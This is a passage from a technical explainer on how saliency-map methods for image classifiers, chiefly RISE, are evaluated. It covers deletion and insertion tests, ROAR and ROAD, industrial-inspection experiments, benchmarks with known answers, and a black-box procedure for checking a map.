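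|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 87.3% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| CAM | – | – | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| c-MWP | 80.0% | 49.6% | 89.2% | 57.4% |

These averages hide the noisy maps mentioned earlier, which Petsiuk and colleagues say occur especially when the objects in an image vary in size. Deletion scores probably miss much of the background noise if the model's output has already collapsed before the test removes those pixels.

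### Objections to the scores

The deletion test and RISE both blacken pixels. If black patches disturb the classifier, they affect both the map and the test of it. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for a dog under a bright sky. Blackening the dog's face lowers the probability by 0.3. The sky is irrelevant, but blackening a patch of it lowers the probability by 0.4 because the patch looks like an object.

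| Order of removal | Curve with black | Area | Curve with realistic filling | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, then face | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Face, then sky | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.575 |

RISE with black masks would rank the sky first, and a deletion test that blacks out pixels would wrongly support that ranking. If the test instead fills the deleted regions with realistic content, the map that ranks the face first gets the better score.

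This objection applies less to the insertion results in the RISE paper, because that test adds pixels to a blurred image instead of a black one. RISE led on this test too, and by wider margins. But Petsiuk and colleagues chose the blurred start partly because it raised every method's score, and a higher score isn't evidence that the test measures faithfulness better.

Partly deleted images also look unlike the photographs the model was trained on. Because of the missingness bias described in the previous section, blackening even unimportant patches can change a classifier's answer. A deletion curve may therefore fall steeply because the evidence the model was using is gone, or only because the image no longer resembles the training photographs.

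Changing the replacement can also change which method looks best. The wafer researchers compared four pairs of a network and an explanation method. When they replaced pixels with zeros, Attention Rollout, which follows a transformer's attention from layer to layer, had the best deletion score, 0.221 on the network ViT-Tiny. When they blurred the pixels instead, its score was 0.693 and it fell to third, while Grad-CAM on a version of ResNet18 went from third, at 0.486, to first, at 0.559. The researchers suggest that blurring a small cluster of defective chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises maps that locate the cluster precisely. That is plausible, and it suggests the blur is a weak test for small defects. But neither test alone would have shown that the ranking depended so heavily on the replacement.

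A method can also improve its score by searching for whatever the test measures. Gu and colleagues use search methods that choose regions by the model's score when only those regions are visible, which is almost exactly what the insertion test records. On ResNet-101, they started a greedy search from a mask found by TRACE, their own method. For correctly classified images, the insertion score improved from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. On another network, CLIP RN101, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 while deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. High insertion scores from such methods mainly show that the search worked, so a score the search did not optimise is better evidence of faithfulness.

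### Retraining and debiased removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the strangeness of partly deleted images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The procedure is:

1. Make an importance map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour.
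3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.
5. Repeat with other shares.

The new network's training images had blanked-out pixels throughout training, so such pixels are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image could not replace.

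However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps describe. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow. A faithful map of that classifier marks the snow, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then learn to recognise the animals instead, so its accuracy may stay high and the faithful map may score poorly. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed pixels were irreplaceable in the dataset, not whether the original model used them.

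ROAR also needs the training data and enough computing power to train many networks. Testing one explanation method at five shares of removed pixels, with five repeats of each, takes 25 networks. For RISE, computing the maps is also a serious obstacle. At 8,000 masks per image, mapping all of ImageNet's training images would take 10.2 billion queries, or about 119 days at 1,000 queries a second. Full prediction difference analysis would take nearly 19 years at that rate. *Does Explainability Transfer?* describes ROAR, one of the earlier benchmarks it lists, as covering only gradient-based methods, which need far less computation.

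*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map traces a sheep exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a sheep-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to identify the class from that shape.

An alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original model and makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to an average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share a side by 1/6 each and the four at the corners by 1/12 each. When neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that the filled area is not conspicuously smooth.

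ROAD needs only the model's outputs, so it works with black-box access and takes as many queries as an ordinary deletion test. It removes the sharp edges and black patches that RISE and the usual deletion test both introduce. But averaging neighbours doesn't produce a plausible background, so a large hole becomes a smooth smear that still doesn't look like a photograph. In small holes, the filling may restore the evidence that was removed, as blurring seems to have done on the wafers. ROAD is a useful second test for a RISE map, although a good result doesn't rule out every artefact.

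### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

The wafer researchers trained four networks on maps of 64 by 64 pixels. They explained 198 test images, 22 from each class, using a method suited to each network's design, with RISE as the control. Every RISE map used 4,000 masks, an 8 by 8 grid and a keep-probability of 0.5. The table shows deletion scores when deleted pixels are replaced with zeros.

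| Network | Method suited to the design | Its score | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.480 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.475 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.508 |

RISE did best on every network. Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order on ResNet18 and slightly worse than random on DenseNet121, although these were the two most accurate classifiers of the four. The researchers conclude that the large differences between the tailored methods came mostly from the methods rather than from what the networks had learned.

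Zero is a sensible replacement here because it is the value of the background outside the wafer. But RISE and the deletion test both used it, and the researchers did not repeat RISE's test with blurring, so the size of RISE's lead may depend on the shared replacement. The comparison between Grad-CAM and the random order is less open to this objection, since neither uses masks.

A second experiment gave a very different result. The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to tell good products from defective ones in the MVTec AD collection, then explained the networks' outputs for 200 images of defective products. The collection includes outlines of the defects, so they could also measure overlap. This is the area shared by the defect and the upper half of the map's values, divided by the total area the two cover.

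| Network | Deletion, tailored method | Deletion, RISE | Overlap, tailored method | Overlap, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

Grad-CAM beat RISE on deletion for three of the networks, and RISE beat Attention Rollout on the fourth. For all four networks, the method with the better deletion score was the one whose maps overlapped less with the actual defect.

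The researchers think the networks' earlier training on ImageNet may explain RISE's poor scores. A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that a black patch on a metal nut itself looks like a defect, and "defective" is the class being scored. Nearly every masked copy would then get a high score, leaving RISE little variation to measure, and the deletion curve would stay high whatever order the pixels were removed in. The insertion results fit this explanation. The insertion test started from an all-black image, and its scores were between 0.79 and 0.94 for every network and method, so the classifier's score seems to have been high with few pixels present as well as with few removed. Running the classifier once on a black image would help test this explanation.

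Finer grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 did not consistently improve RISE. This is weak evidence that resolution isn't the problem, because the researchers tested the finer grids on only 50 images and kept to 4,000 masks, although finer grids need many more.

### RISE on eight kinds of network

*Does Explainability Transfer?* covers more methods and networks but runs no deletion or insertion test of the kind described above. It applies 13 methods to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven networks from the vision transformer family. Two of the methods work on only one network, so the full comparison covers 11.

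| Measure | RISE's result |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | 82% on ResNet-50, tied for last; 68% to 92% on the other networks |
| Stability when the image changes slightly | Best average rank of the eleven, 2.5 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Highest on three of the eight networks |
| Faithfulness correlation | Close to zero, as for every method |
| Concentration of the map in a few pixels | Lowest of the eleven |
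| Time per map | 0.67 seconds, against 0.03 for Grad-CAM |

The two faithfulness measures compare the attributions of groups of pixels with the change in score when those pixels are altered. Neither separates the methods reliably. The faithfulness correlation varied far less between methods than between images, and a statistical test found no sign that any method was better (p = 0.57). The settings may explain this. Each trial altered 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, which hardly changes the score. If the pixels are scattered at random, their total attribution in a smooth map will also be almost the same in each trial, which leaves little variation to correlate. The faithfulness estimate came closer to separating the methods, but the differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for using five measures (p = 0.055).

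RISE's good stability result is also less impressive than it looks, because a map can be stable by ignoring the image, as the red patch on the wafers shows. RISE's background level may have helped too. Its concentration scores were only 0.02 to 0.04, whereas values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.33. Scores that low suggest the maps still contained a large constant background when the researchers measured them, which would make them look both diffuse and stable.

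The paper does not give the number of masks, but 0.67 seconds per map suggests well under 4,000, which may have lowered RISE's score in the pointing game. The methods' ranking also depended heavily on the network. The pointing game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one of the newest designs. RISE's lead on ResNet-50 and VGG16 in 2018 is therefore weak evidence about how it would rank on a current transformer.

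Neither of these 2026 studies tested prediction difference analysis. The closest method they tested was occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method of sliding a patch across the image. It beat RISE in the pointing game on seven of the eight networks but was much less stable. Occlusion doesn't fill the covered area with plausible values or measure changes in log odds, so its results are weak evidence about the image version of prediction difference analysis by Zintgraf and colleagues. An ordinary deletion test would also suit that version poorly. Conditional sampling gives a low value to a patch that the model uses if the surrounding pixels predict its contents, but blackening many such patches together can still lower the model's score sharply. A fairer test would fill the removed pixels with samples from a conditional model.

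### Tests with a known answer

All these scores are indirect, because nobody knows which pixels the model used. Researchers can get around this by planting a clue in the training images for the model to use. To test D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on images with coloured dots next to certain objects. They confirmed that the detector relied on the dots before checking the maps, which matters because a network may ignore a planted clue and use something else.

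Computer-generated images give similar control on a larger scale. *Does Explainability Transfer?* cites two such benchmarks, CLEVR-XAI (2022) and FunnyBirds (2023). CLEVR-XAI tests how well gradient-based and CAM methods locate the right part of a scene. FunnyBirds consists of artificial birds assembled from parts, and it also covers methods that alter the input, as RISE does. Removing a wing before the image is rendered leaves no hole in the picture, which avoids the main objection to deletion tests. However, a method might do well on simple artificial birds and badly on photographs. The 2026 benchmark leaves an extension to FunnyBirds for future work.

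Someone who cannot train the model can still test RISE on a function whose important region is known. A user can write a short function that returns the average brightness of one square in the image, and run RISE on it instead of the classifier. The map should be highest over the square. This test takes very little work and catches mistakes such as a swapped keep-probability, masks misaligned with the image, or a grid too coarse for the object. It checks the software and the settings, but does not show how the real model reacts to masks.

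### Checking a map with black-box access

The following procedure needs only the ability to submit images and read scores. The query counts are for RISE with 4,000 masks.

1. **Repeat the map with new masks.** Make a second map from an independent set of masks and compute the correlation between the two, as described in the section on RISE's settings. If it is low, add masks before doing anything else. With prediction difference analysis on images, draw new replacement samples instead. This step takes 8,000 queries for both maps.

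2. **Change the replacement value.** Make a third map with a strong blur or a different colour, and correlate it with the first. Suppose the maps from different masks correlate at 0.93 and the maps from different replacements at 0.55. The replacement is then responsible for much of the pattern, and only regions that stand out in both maps deserve attention. This takes another 4,000 queries.

3. **Compare the map with random maps.** Random single pixels make a poor comparison, because they leave a speckled image that can upset a classifier in its own way. A better random map comes from shuffling the recorded scores among the masks and computing the weighted sum again. It is as smooth as the real map, contains no information about the model and needs no new queries to make. With 19 shuffled maps, a real map that was no better than chance would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the best deletion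 score. Deletion and insertion curves of 20 steps for all 20 maps take 840 queries. It is best to use a different replacement here from the one that made the map. For prediction difference analysis, maps of other photographs can serve as the comparison.

4. **Test the map's claim with a direct edit.** Write down what the map implies, make one realistic change to the image and see whether the score moves as predicted. In the photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" was red over the black sheep. If the map is right, painting that sheep out with grass should lower the probability of "cow" from 17%. Turning its wool white would test whether the colour is responsible. Each edit needs a control, such as painting out an equally large area with low values in the map, because any edit may disturb the classifier a little. This takes only a handful of queries.

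If a map passes the first three steps and fails the fourth, the edit is usually the better guide, provided it looks natural and the control had little effect. The map may have failed because other parts of the image also support the class. If so, removing the second-highest region as well should lower the score. A single edited photograph supports a claim about that photograph only. To show that a classifier generally treats dark wool as a sign of a cow, a user would have to recolour the sheep in many pictures and count how often "cow" becomes more likely.
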